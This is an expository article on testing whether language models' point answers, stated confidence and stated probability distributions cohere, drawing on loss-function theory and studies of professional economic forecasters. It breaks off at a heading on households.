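# Checking language models for coherence between their stated answers and stated distributions

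## Three ways to ask a model the same question

A large language model will answer almost any question, including questions that nobody can yet settle. A user who wants to know how far to trust the answer can put the question in three ways: ask for a single answer, ask how confident the model is in that answer, or ask for a probability for each possible answer. The model responds to each request separately, and nothing in how it works guarantees that the responses agree.

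Checking for coherence means comparing the replies to see whether a single set of probabilities is consistent with all of them. Economists have done this with human forecasters for two decades. The proposal is to do the same with language models, and to treat the result as evidence about whether a model's probabilities match how often events happen and whether the model reports what it believes.

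### An example: inflation in 2027

Every quarter the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a panel of professional forecasters about the American economy, including core PCE inflation, which measures the rise in consumer prices excluding food and energy. In its *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median prediction for 2027 was 2.4 percent. The panel also gave the probability that the figure would fall in each of ten ranges.

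Suppose someone sends a language model three requests about the same item, the first two in one conversation and the third in a new one. The table shows two invented sets of replies.

| Request | Replies that fit together | Replies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Best prediction of inflation in 2027 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Confidence that the figure will lie between 2% and 3% | 50% | 80% |
| Probability of 0% to 1% | 5% | 0% |
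| Probability of 1% to 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of 2% to 3% | 50% | 30% |
| Probability of 3% to 4% | 20% | 40% |
| Probability of 4% to 5% | 5% | 20% |

The second request specifies a range because forecasts of a continuous quantity are almost never exactly right, so confidence in "2.4%" means little without a rule for how close counts as correct.

The answers in the middle column all agree. The model gives 50% to the range from 2% to 3% both times. The median of its distribution, the value with half the probability on either side, must lie in that range, since a quarter of the probability falls below 2% and three quarters below 3%. The mean must lie there too, because it would be 2.0% if all the probability in each range were at the bottom edge and 3.0% if it were at the top. A prediction of 2.4% is a reasonable summary of the distribution by any of these measures.

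The answers in the right-hand column have two faults. First, the model puts the chance of inflation between 2% and 3% at 80% in one conversation and at 30% in the other, and no single probability distribution allows both. Second, its prediction of 2.4% is hard to reconcile with the probabilities listed below it, which imply a mean of at least 2.7% and a median of at least 3%. This second fault is less clear-cut, because "best prediction" does not specify which summary of the distribution to give, and a forecaster for whom guessing too high is worse than guessing too low might sensibly choose a low figure.

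Using a fresh conversation for each question matters because it keeps the model from fitting its answers together. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) notes that a model given all the candidate answers together can make its percentages add up by simple arithmetic. The 100% total of the last five rows in each column is therefore weak evidence of coherence. Comparing replies that the model produced separately is more informative.

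### The three reports

A *point answer* is the single value or option that a model gives, here 2.4%. *Stated confidence* is the probability the model gives that its point answer is right, in words or digits. Many papers call it verbalized confidence. A *stated distribution* is the set of probabilities that the model writes down for all the possible answers. It can be a list, a histogram like the one above, or a set of quantiles, such as the value that inflation has a 10% chance of falling below.

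The same three forms apply to questions whose answers aren't numbers. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking for the main city of France. A model can answer "Paris", answer "Paris" with 75% confidence, or write a sentence that gives Paris 75% and mentions Toulouse and Marseille as alternatives. Only the third form shows which answers the remaining 25% covers.

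*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) treats an answer and its confidence as two features of one distribution. On this reading, when a question has a fixed list of options, the model's answer should be the most probable option in its stated distribution, and its stated confidence should equal that option's probability. Numerical questions are harder because the answer could reasonably be the mean, median or mode of the distribution.

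### Accuracy, calibration, coherence and honesty

*Accuracy* is closeness to the truth. If inflation in 2027 turns out to be 2.5%, the prediction of 2.4% was accurate, and it was equally accurate in both columns of the table.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated model gives statements a 70% probability, about 70% of them turn out true. Measuring this takes many questions with known answers. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models to estimate population statistics and to give ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, which is very poor calibration.

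A set of reports is *coherent* if a single probability distribution could lie behind them all. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. Coherent figures would total 100%, but the average totals ranged from roughly 135% to 315%. The totals were higher when the prompt presented the option as the model's own answer than when it presented the option as coming from the user.

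*Honesty* is saying what one believes, whether or not it is true. This definition is hard to apply to a language model because it assumes that the model has beliefs. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites an argument by Herrmann and Levinstein that a single verbal report is not enough to establish a belief, and that attributing one to a model should depend on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs.

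Coherence may bear on honesty because if one belief produced all three replies, they would agree. When they disagree, something else must have shaped at least one of them, perhaps training that rewarded reassuring or confident answers.

### How calibration and coherence come apart

A model can be coherent but badly calibrated. Suppose it rains in a town on three days in ten, and a model gives rain a 90% chance and dry weather a 10% chance every day. The two figures always add up to 100%, so comparing them reveals no fault. In a more extreme example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, which is coherent but absurd.

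A model can also be perfectly calibrated but incoherent. Suppose someone asks a model about ten tennis matches, with a separate question for each player's chance of winning. In five matches, the model gives both players 60%. In the other five, it gives one player 60% and the opponent 20%, and the player with 60% wins four times. The model has used 60% fifteen times, and nine of those players won, five in the first group (since every match has one winner) and four in the second. Nine out of fifteen is 60%. The model has used 20% five times, and one of those players won, which is 20%. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated, but it is incoherent about every match because the two players' chances add up to 120% in the first group and 80% in the second.

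In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou found that widely used methods of obtaining confidence from models look well calibrated but break the rules of probability. Models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time, and common methods for reducing calibration error left these violations unchanged.

Coherence and accuracy can still be related. When Andrews and Sarkar ranked fifteen models by the coherence of their stock return forecasts, the order was close to the ranking by forecasting error, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence scores may therefore help identify which of several models forecasts better, at least in that domain. As the rain example shows, they cannot establish that any particular model forecasts well.

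### What the check offers

The main advantage of this check is that researchers don't need to know the correct answers, so they don't have to label data or wait for an outcome. Andrews (2026) argues more generally in *Revealed Rationality* that a researcher can test a model's replies against the axioms of probability using only the replies and the known logical relations between the questions.

Annual inflation has only one outcome a year, so measuring calibration on future inflation alone would take decades. Asking about past years is faster, but those figures may be in a model's training data. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for American inflation. ChatGPT's forecasts matched existing benchmarks when prompts only simulated a past date, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale. A coherence check can use the 2027 question now,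 before the answer exists.

A coherence check can also cover forecasts much further ahead. Andrews and Sarkar asked models for probabilities about a stock's return on a single trading day two, five and ten years after the forecast. They measured incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at the stated probabilities. This profit was between 0.7% and 0.8% of the amount staked for all three dates. Nobody can score the accuracy of the ten-year forecasts until the mid-2030s.

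The check also uses only text, so an outsider can run it on a commercial model. Other methods need more access. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) recovers the mean, median and quantiles of a model's numerical predictions from its internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes while producing its output. However, a model's text may leave out information that is present in its internals. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), estimates read from the internals of forecasting models were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence.

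The wording of a request also affects the reply. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of asking for confidence. One asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Another let the model answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Confidence varied so much with the format that the paper rejects the idea that a single stable quantity underlies it. Some mismatches between the three reports will therefore reflect the form of the question, and anyone checking coherence has to allow for that before drawing larger conclusions.

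### Origin and present state

The comparison of point answers with distributions comes from survey research. In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006) observed that surveys usually ask people for their "best prediction" without defining "best", so two forecasters may give different numbers despite having identical beliefs, or the same number despite having different ones. They compared the two kinds of answer using the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asked the same people for both a number and probabilities. Most predictions were consistent with the forecaster's own distribution, but those that were not tended to be more optimistic than the distribution implied. Engelberg and colleagues concluded that such surveys should ask for probabilities instead of single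 numbers, though the Philadelphia survey still asks for both.

They traced the idea back further, to Juster's 1966 paper on consumers' buying plans. Juster suggested that a plain answer summarizes a probability, so people who say they intend to buy something mean that the probability is high enough to make "yes" a more accurate answer than "no".

Researchers have built most parts of the check for language models, but separately. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked the same models the same medical and general-knowledge questions, obtained both stated confidence and stated distributions, and scored each against the correct answers. For GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice questions, asking for a distribution cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.263 to 0.136, while the share of correct answers hardly changed (72.0% against 71.4%). The two requests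 must therefore have produced different probabilities. This is indirect evidence of the kind of mismatch the check looks for, although these questions asked the model to choose among options, not estimate quantities.

Work on numerical questions has mostly compared models' answers with the truth. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested estimates and 99% confidence ranges, and found that the ranges contained the true value 65% of the time. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that forecasts were too optimistic and their ranges too narrow. Tests of whether a model's reports agree with each other have so far compared other kinds of reports. Andrews and Sarkar compare a model's probabilities with each other, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's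 probabilities with its decisions.

Several economists have also given inflation surveys to models. *Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models* (Zarifhonarvar, 2025) compared the models' answers with a consumer survey, and Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) reproduced an experiment on inflation expectations at a thousandth of the cost of the human version. *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) had models answer the Philadelphia Fed's questionnaire as individual panelists, and the models' predictions were often more accurate than the humans'.

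No known study has collected all three reports from a model on the same numerical quantities and checked whether they agree. A researcher could run one just by adding the question about confidence to the Philadelphia questionnaire, which already pairs a request for a number with a request for probabilities.

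## What a single-number answer says about the distribution behind it

A forecaster who predicts 2.4% inflation for 2027 has picked one number to represent the many outcomes they consider possible. A rule that turns a distribution into a single number is called a *functional*. The mean, median, mode and 90th percentile are all examples. Which functional is best depends on the *loss function*, a rule that assigns a penalty to each possible error.

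A point answer can therefore be compared with a distribution only under some assumption about which functional the forecaster used.

### Matching the answer to the cost of errors

Suppose a forecaster's penalty depends on how far the answer is from the outcome, and the forecaster wants to minimize the average penalty.

Under *squared error*, the penalty is the square of the distance between the answer and the outcome, so the penalty for an error of 10 is a hundred times the penalty for an error of 1. The average penalty for an answer x is the variance of the distribution plus (x − mean)². The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best answer is the mean, which makes the second term zero.

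Under *absolute error*, the penalty is the distance between the answer and the outcome. If the forecaster raises the answer by a small amount, the penalty falls by that amount when the outcome lies above the answer and rises by the same amount when it lies below. Raising the answer reduces the expected penalty as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, so the best answer is the median.

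Under *hit-or-miss* scoring, the forecaster receives a fixed penalty unless the answer is within some tolerance of the outcome. If the quantity has a short list of possible values and the answer must match exactly, the best answer is the mode. For a continuous quantity, the best answer is the midpoint of the interval, twice as wide as the tolerance, that holds the most probability. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) notes that this midpoint approaches the mode only as the tolerance shrinks to zero. Heinrich proved in 2014 that no loss function makes the mode exactly the best answer for continuous distributions in general. According to *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019), nobody has found one even for distributions with a single peak.

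### When errors in one direction cost more

In many real decisions, an error in one direction is worse than an equal error in the other. A newsagent who orders too few papers loses the profit, *a*, on each missed sale, and one who orders too many loses the wholesale price, *b*, of each leftover copy.

One extra copy saves *a* if demand exceeds the order and wastes *b* if it doesn't. Let F be the probability that demand is no higher than the order. Ordering another copy is worthwhile as long as a(1 − F) is greater than bF, and the two are equal when F = a/(a + b). The best order is therefore the a/(a + b) quantile of demand. If a missed sale costs $3 and a leftover costs $1, the newsagent should order enough to meet demand on 75% of days. If the two costs are equal, the best order is again the median.

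*Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) derives the same formula for forecasts, with *a* as the loss per unit of under-prediction and *b* as the loss per unit of over-prediction. The formula holds for a distribution of any shape. It also applies to decisions about how much protection to buy, as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows. If each unit of protection costs a quarter of the damage it would prevent, the best level of protection is the 75th percentile of the threat. Electricity companies face a similar choice when they decide how much reserve power to hold.

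If squared errors on one side count more than those on the other, the best answer is an *expectile*, the squared-error counterpart of a quantile. The 0.5 expectile is the mean, just as the 0.5 quantile is the median. The 0.75 expectile is the best answer when squared errors from under-prediction count three times as much as those from over-prediction.

### One distribution, four best estimates

These distinctions matter most when a distribution is skewed. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new product's sales are as likely to be above 100 units as below, and could easily be several times larger or smaller than that. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of sales follows a normal curve, is a natural way to describe this. With a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale, about two thirds of the probability lies between 37 and 272 units.

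| Cost of errors | Best answer | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Hit-or-miss, with a very small tolerance | Mode | 37 |
| Absolute error | Median | 100 |
| Squared error | Mean | 165 |
| Each unit of under-prediction costs three times as much as a unit of over-prediction | 75th percentile | 196 |

All four numbers come from the same beliefs, and each is an honest answer to "What is your best estimate?", although the largest is more than five times the smallest.

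The details of the scoring can move the answer further. Under hit-or-miss scoring, the best answer is 38 if the forecast has to be within 10 units and 62 if it has to be within 50. Many businesses use absolute percentage error, which is the size of the error divided by the actual outcome. In three surveys that Gneiting cites, 44% to 52% of respondents used it. This measure favors low forecasts, so for this product the best answer would be 37, far below the median.

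The example also shows why a high number is weak evidence of optimism. A forecaster who reports the mean, 165, thinks there is a 69% chance that sales will fall short of it. An observer who mistook 165 for the median would think the forecaster was too optimistic.

### Why the tilt grows with uncertainty

In a normal distribution the mean, median and mode are the same number, so the choice between them makes no difference. Lopsided costs still do. Christoffersen and Diebold show that, when costs rise in proportion to the error on each side, the best answer is

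mean + k × standard deviation,

where k is the a/(a + b) quantile of the standard normal distribution. If under-prediction costs three times as much as over-prediction, k is about 0.67. If over-prediction costs three times as much, k is about −0.67.

A forecaster in this last position might have a distribution for inflation with a mean of 2.4%. The best answer is about 2.1% if the standard deviation is half a percentage point, and about 1.7% if it is one point. Doubling the uncertainty moves the answer twice as far from the mean, even though the mean and the forecaster's loss function stay the same.

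In 1969, Granger added a constant to the mean because his model assumed that uncertainty never changed. Christoffersen and Diebold later found that in calm periods, a forecaster who always applies the adjustment suited to average conditions can do worse than one who reports the mean and ignores that errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other.

The tilt can grow even faster under other loss functions. Under linex loss, the loss rises roughly in proportion to the error on one side and exponentially on the other. The best adjustment is then proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the adjustment.

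A forecaster's point answers may differ from the center of the stated distributions because errors in one direction matter more than errors in the other. If so, the gap should be larger on questions where the distributions are wider, which a coherence check can test. A gap of the same size on every question would need another explanation.

### Why "give me a forecast" is not enough

Engelberg and colleagues complain that "best predictions" are undefined. Gneiting goes further, arguing that requesting an unspecified kind of forecast and then scoring it by an unspecified measure "is not a meaningful endeavor".

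Gneiting supports this with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knows how the simulation generates the prices and always predicts the true mean. An "optimist" predicts 5 every day, and a "pessimist" predicts 0.05. Gneiting scored all three on four common measures, where lower scores are better. One of these, relative error, divides the error by the forecast. He then added a fourth forecaster, who knows what the statistician knows, is told the measure in advance, and chooses the best answer for it.

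| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Knows the measure in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing about the market, beats the statistician on two of the four measures, and the optimist does best on another. The fourth forecaster matches or beats the other three on every measure, but only by giving a different forecast for each measure. The best forecast is the mean under squared error, a little under half the mean under absolute error, almost zero under absolute percentage error, and more than twice the mean under relative error.

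Gneiting suggests that whoever requests a forecast either announce the scoring rule beforehand, or name the functional and then use a scoring rule for which that functional is the best answer. He gives the US Census Bureau as an example of what happens otherwise. The bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including squared error and absolute percentage error. Its staff could not optimize the estimates for both, because the best answer under each is a different functional.

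### Working backwards from the answers

Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, argue that when nobody has named the functional, an observer can infer it from a forecaster's past forecasts and their outcomes, but can't infer the loss function.

Single-number answers can't identify a forecaster's loss function, because many loss functions have the same best answer. One that economists use for volatile quantities is y/x − ln(y/x) − 1, where x is the forecast and y the outcome. If the outcome is 100, the loss is 0.31 for a forecast of 50 and 0.07 for a forecast of 150, so it is more than four times as large for the under-prediction. The best answer is nevertheless the mean, as it is under squared error. Two forecasters with the same beliefs would therefore always give the same answers, even if one used this loss function and the other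 used squared error. An answer equal to the mean doesn't prove that the forecaster treats over-prediction and under-prediction as equally bad.

With enough forecasts and outcomes, an observer can test which functional of the distribution, such as the mean or a percentile, a forecaster is reporting. If the forecaster reports the 75th percentile of a well-calibrated distribution, about three quarters of outcomes will fall below the forecast. If the forecaster reports the mean, the errors will average about zero.

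Single-number answers can't show which functional a forecaster is reporting when two functionals give the same number on every question. The mean and median of a symmetric distribution are equal, so no amount of data will separate them. The same can happen with functionals away from the center. Schmidt and colleagues simulate a forecaster with normal distributions who always reports the mean minus a quarter of a standard deviation. That number is both the 0.401 quantile and the 0.351 expectile, and both interpretations are equally valid.

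The mean, median and mode usually differ when a quantity is skewed, which can make it possible to tell which one people report. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Fed survey that asks people what they expect to earn in four months. The answers were compatible with people reporting the mode, but not the mean or median. Ordinary respondents may therefore be giving the most likely outcome, though many users of such surveys assume they are giving the mean.

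A coherence check has an advantage over these methods because the forecaster states the distribution. An observer can see where the point answer falls in it without waiting for outcomes or assuming that the forecaster is well calibrated. But an observer can learn little from a single question without knowing which functional the forecaster reported. Any number inside the range of a continuous distribution is one of its quantiles, so some ratio of penalties for overestimating and underestimating would justify it.

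Several questions with different amounts of uncertainty are more informative than one. In the sales example, 165 could be the mean or the 69th percentile. Suppose the forecaster also gives a distribution for a more familiar product, with the same median of 100 but half the standard deviation on the log scale. Its mean is 113 and its 69th percentile is 128, so a second point answer would show which one the forecaster was using.

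### Multiple-choice questions

The problem is much simpler when a question has a fixed list of options. If a correct answer earns one point and every wrong answer earns nothing, an option's expected score equals its probability. The coherent answer is therefore the most probable option, even if its probability is only 30%. If two options tie for most probable, either is coherent. Options such as Paris and Toulouse have no order, so their distribution has a mode but no mean or median.

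The rule depends on plain accuracy scoring. Under the earlier answer-or-pass format, with one point for a correct answer and minus two for a wrong one, a model should pass unless its best option has a probability above two thirds. When the options are numbers, the size of the error may also matter. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model predicting how many stars a reviewer gave a keyboard. The model puts 30% on one star, 30% on three and 40% on five. Five stars is the best answer if only an exact match counts. Under absolute error, the best answer is the median, three stars, which has an average error of 1.4 stars, compared with 1.8 for five.

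Language models usually produce something close to the first kind of answer, regardless of how much each kind of error matters to the user. In greedy decoding, the most common setup, the model writes the most probable next piece of text at each step. *RELISH* (2026), a paper on numerical prediction, notes that generating numbers as text ignores how close the candidates are to one another. For example, the probability on 3.9 does not add support for an answer of 4.0.

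Choosing a summary statistic that suits the scoring measure can improve results. Lukasik and colleagues drew 16 answers from each of several models and took the mean or the median, depending on the measure. When the smallest PaLM-2 model predicted Amazon star ratings, its average error was 0.474 stars with the median and 0.495 with greedy decoding. For the largest, the median reduced the error by only 0.003 stars. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), models graded other models' responses. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by their token probabilities, was more accurate than taking the most probable grade in 92 of 120 comparisons.

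A model's number may not be the mode of its distribution, though, because many models write numbers in pieces, and the most probable first piece may not be the start of the most probable number. Suppose a model that writes one digit at a time gives 40 a probability of 30%, 31 a probability of 24%, and 32 and 33 a probability of 23% each. The first digit is 3 with a probability of 70%, so greedy decoding picks 3 and then 1, producing 31, although 40 is the most probable number.

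In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, researchers used the internal representations of Llama-2-7B to recover the mean and median of its predictions more precisely than they could recover its greedy answer. Llama-2-7B is an older model that writes numbers digit by digit, and the researchers suggest that its greedy answer is a by-product of this process rather than a definite summary of the distribution. A model's point answer to a numerical question may therefore match no standard functional of its distribution, such as its mean or median.

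### Making the comparison fair

The simplest solution is to name the functional in the question. A researcher can ask for the median and then compare the reply with the median of the stated distribution. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting time series, also names the functional when it tests accuracy. It asks language models for a median and scores the reply as one.

The choice of functional matters because some are harder to report than others. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment by Peterson and Miller in which people predicted the mode and median accurately with the right incentives, but had trouble with the mean. A language model might have similar trouble, and a calculation error would then look like an incoherent belief.

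Telling the model the penalties for errors is equally valid in theory, but it gives the model more to work out. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave the newsagent's problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, all now old. The models ordered too little when the best quantile was high and too much when it was low, as people do, although GPT-4o came close to the best order. The errors persisted even when the prompt included the formula. A model could therefore have a coherent distribution and still give the wrong point answer for the stated penalties.

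If the question doesn't name a functional, a fair check has to accept several. It could accept the mean, the median, the mode and anything between them. The strictness of this rule depends on the shape of the distribution. In the sales example, it would accept any answer from 37 to 165, a range that holds more than half of the probability. For a symmetric distribution with one peak, all three are the same number, so this rule is as strict as naming the functional. An observer can't tell which of the three a forecaster used in that case, but the check doesn't require that information.

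The mismatched replies about inflation in 2027 fail even the lenient version of the check, because the prediction of 2.4% is below the mean, the median and the most probable range of the model's distribution. Only a heavier penalty for over-predicting than for under-predicting could justify it. The model gave a 10% probability to inflation below 2% and a 40% probability to inflation below 3%, so 2.4% lies between the 10th and 40th percentiles. By the quantile formula, each point of over-prediction would have to be penalized 1.5 to 9 times as heavily as a point of under-prediction.

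## How far human forecasters' point predictions depart from their own distributions

Professional economic forecasters usually give a point prediction that fits the probabilities they state. In the best-known American data, about one prediction in seven doesn't fit, and most of those make the economy look better than the forecaster's probabilities do. Households that answer similar questions show larger mismatches, which shrink with practice.

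### The Philadelphia survey

Engelberg and colleagues took 3,173 pairs of forecasts from the Philadelphia Fed's 1992–2004 surveys. The forecasts came from 116 people, about 31 of whom answered each survey. Each pair consisted of a prediction of GDP growth or inflation for the current year and probabilities for ten intervals. The intervals were one percentage point wide, except for an open-ended one at each end.

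The survey asked forecasters to predict the levels of GDP and the price index, but to give probabilities for percentage changes in them. Because the questionnaire printed the previous year's level, Engelberg and colleagues could convert each predicted level into a growth rate. They left out predictions for the following year because the starting level would itself have been a forecast.

### Finding the mean, median and mode from intervals

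Engelberg and colleagues compared each prediction with the lowest and highest values that the forecaster's mean and median could take, as in the example of inflation in 2027. In their own example, a forecaster gives these probabilities:

| Inflation | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 20% |
| 1% to 2% | 20% |
| 2% to 3% | 30% |
| 3% to 4% | 20% |
| 4% to 5% | 10% |

The median must be between 2% and 3%. With all the probability at the bottom edges of the intervals, the mean would be

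0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.8%.

Moving all the probability to the top edges adds one percentage point, so the mean is between 1.8% and 2.8%. A prediction of 2.5% could be either the mean or the median, 1.9% could be the mean but not the median, and 1.5% could be neither.

These bounds hold for any continuous distribution that matches the stated probabilities. Bounding the mode requires an extra assumption, because any interval could contain a narrow spike. Engelberg and colleagues assumed that the mode lies in the interval with the most probability, here 2% to 3%.

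The test is lenient because a prediction can be most of a percentage point away from the forecaster's true mean and still fall inside the bounds. If a forecaster gives any probability to an open-ended interval, such as inflation of 8% or more, the mean has no limit on that side. This happened in 363 of the 3,173 cases. The share of predictions outside the bounds is therefore a minimum estimate of how many forecasters reported something other than the mean.

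### How often predictions fell outside the bounds

The table shows the percentage of predictions that fell inside each set of bounds, by the quarter in which the forecaster answered.

| | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth: mean | 83 | 82 | 89 | 94 |
| Growth: median | 75 | 77 | 88 | 90 |
| Growth: mode | 85 | 87 | 90 | 92 |
| Inflation: mean | 82 | 84 | 84 | 89 |
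| Inflation: median | 79 | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Inflation: mode | 84 | 86 | 87 | 90 |

Consistency rises during the year because forecasters become more certain as less of the year remains. The share who put all their probability for growth into one or two intervals rose from 7% in the first quarter to 59% in the fourth. The mean, median and mode of a narrow distribution are close together, so it matters less which one a forecaster reports.

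Over all four quarters, 443 of the 3,173 predictions (14%) fell outside the bounds on the mean. Among these, 73% of the growth predictions were too high and 94% of the inflation predictions were too low. High growth and low inflation are usually good news, so both sets of predictions were mostly too favorable. About 12% of all predictions were more favorable than the forecaster's own mean could be, and about 2% were less favorable.

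The tendency for growth predictions to be too high is weaker if forecasters were reporting the mode. Of the growth predictions outside the bounds on the mode, 59% were too high, compared with 74% of those outside the bounds on the median. The inflation result is strong on all three measures.

### Turning a prediction into a percentile

Because the bounds are so wide, Engelberg and colleagues also fitted a curve to each histogram and recorded where the prediction fell on it. When a forecaster used three or more intervals, they fitted a generalized beta distribution, a flexible curve with a single peak that can lean to either side. They chose the version whose cumulative probabilities were closest to the forecaster's own at the edges of the intervals. One or two intervals gave too little information for this, so they used a symmetrical triangle instead.

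Suppose a forecaster is certain that inflation will be between 3% and 4%, and predicts 3.2%. The prediction is within the bounds on the mean, median and mode. But the fitted triangle peaks at 3.5%, and the prediction is at its 8th percentile. The triangle reveals a gap that the bounds don't, but only by assuming a shape the forecaster never stated.

If forecasters reported their medians with random error, about half of the predictions would be at or below the fitted median. The actual figures were 41% for growth and 71% for inflation, so the lean toward favorable outcomes appears across the whole sample as well as among the predictions that fail the bounds test.

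The gap between the prediction and the fitted median also tended to be larger when the forecaster was less certain. Engelberg and colleagues measured uncertainty by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the fitted curve. Its correlation with the size of the gap was 0.25 for growth and 0.29 for inflation. Forecasters who always report the same favorable percentile would produce this pattern. However, the correlation is modest, and the size of the gap doesn't show whether the prediction was above or below the median. Careless answers that miss by more when the distribution is wide would produce the same pattern without favoring good outcomes.

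### Whether the same people do it again

The survey gives each forecaster an identification number, so researchers can follow individuals across surveys. The table groups forecasters by whether their prediction was inside the bounds on their mean or more favorable than those bounds allowed. For each group, it shows the percentage whose prediction was too favorable in a later survey.

| | Next quarter | One year later | Three years later |
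|---|---|---|---|
| Growth: too high at first | 25 | 21 | 26 |
| Growth: inside the bounds at first | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Inflation: too low at first | 33 | 18 | 17 |
| Inflation: inside the bounds at first | 10 | 11 | 9 |

Forecasters who gave a favorable number once were about two to four times as likely to do so again, though the three-year figures for these forecasters rest on only about 60 cases each. But in the next quarter, 73% of those whose growth prediction had been too high were back inside the bounds, as were 67% of those whose inflation prediction had been too low.

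The percentiles show a similar pattern over short periods. The correlation between a forecaster's percentile in one quarter and the next was 0.26 for growth and 0.22 for inflation. After a year, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.05. Some forecasters seem to habitually report favorable numbers, but a forecaster's past percentile is a poor guide to where their prediction will fall in their distribution a year later.

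### Four decades of the same survey

Clements (2025), in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, applied the bounds to a much longer record, from 1981 to the end of 2019. The nearly 17,000 pairs include predictions for the following year. The table gives the percentage of predictions inside, below and above the bounds on the mean.

| Forecast | Growth: inside | Below | Above | Inflation: inside | Below | Above |
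|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year, made in first quarter | 76.9 | 4.7 | 18.4 | 78.9 | 16.0 | 5.2 |
| Next year, made in fourth quarter | 84.1 | 4.2 | 11.7 | 80.6 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| This year, made in first quarter | 81.9 | 6.5 | 11.6 | 76.7 | 20.3 | 3.0 |
| This year, made in fourth quarter | 92.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 87.0 | 10.7 | 2.4 |

The favorable lean also appears in the longer sample, and a few unusual forecasters or periods don't account for it. Inconsistent pairs of point predictions and distributions occur across the panel and throughout the four decades.

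The average gap between forecasters' point predictions and the means of their histograms is small. Clements estimates that forecasters who had not changed their inflation prediction since the previous quarter had predictions about 0.15 percentage points below their histogram means. For growth, the prediction was about 0.1 points above the mean for the following year and almost equal to it for the current year.

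The longer record also makes the growth result look less secure. When Clements used the mode instead of the mean, growth predictions that were too low outnumbered those that were too high at seven of the eight forecast horizons. A forecaster who sees a small chance of a deep recession will have a mean below the most likely growth rate, so a prediction of the most likely rate will look optimistic compared with the mean, even though it accurately summarizes the distribution. Inflation predictions that were too low outnumbered those that were too high by at least two to one on every measure and at every horizon.

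Interval width also affects the results. The survey used two-point intervals for inflation until 1991, one-point intervals from 1992 to 2013, and half-point intervals from 2014. For current-year predictions made in the second quarter, the share of point predictions outside the bounds on the mean rose from 15% to 20%, then to 28%, over the three periods. Clements suggests that narrower intervals make the task more complex. They also make the test stricter, because the bounds on the mean are only as wide as the intervals. A prediction 0.6 points from the mean can pass when the intervals are one point wide but must fail when they are half a point wide. Failure rates from surveys with different intervals are therefore not directly comparable.

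Forecasters' point predictions didn't always lean in the same direction, either. In forecasts of the next year's inflation made in the first half of each year from 2014 to 2019, about 16% of point predictions were above the bounds implied by the forecasters' own distributions and 13% were below.

*Probability Distributions or Point Predictions?* (Clements, 2012) cites studies that found a similar pattern outside the United States, among forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, where it was clearest for growth.

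### Households

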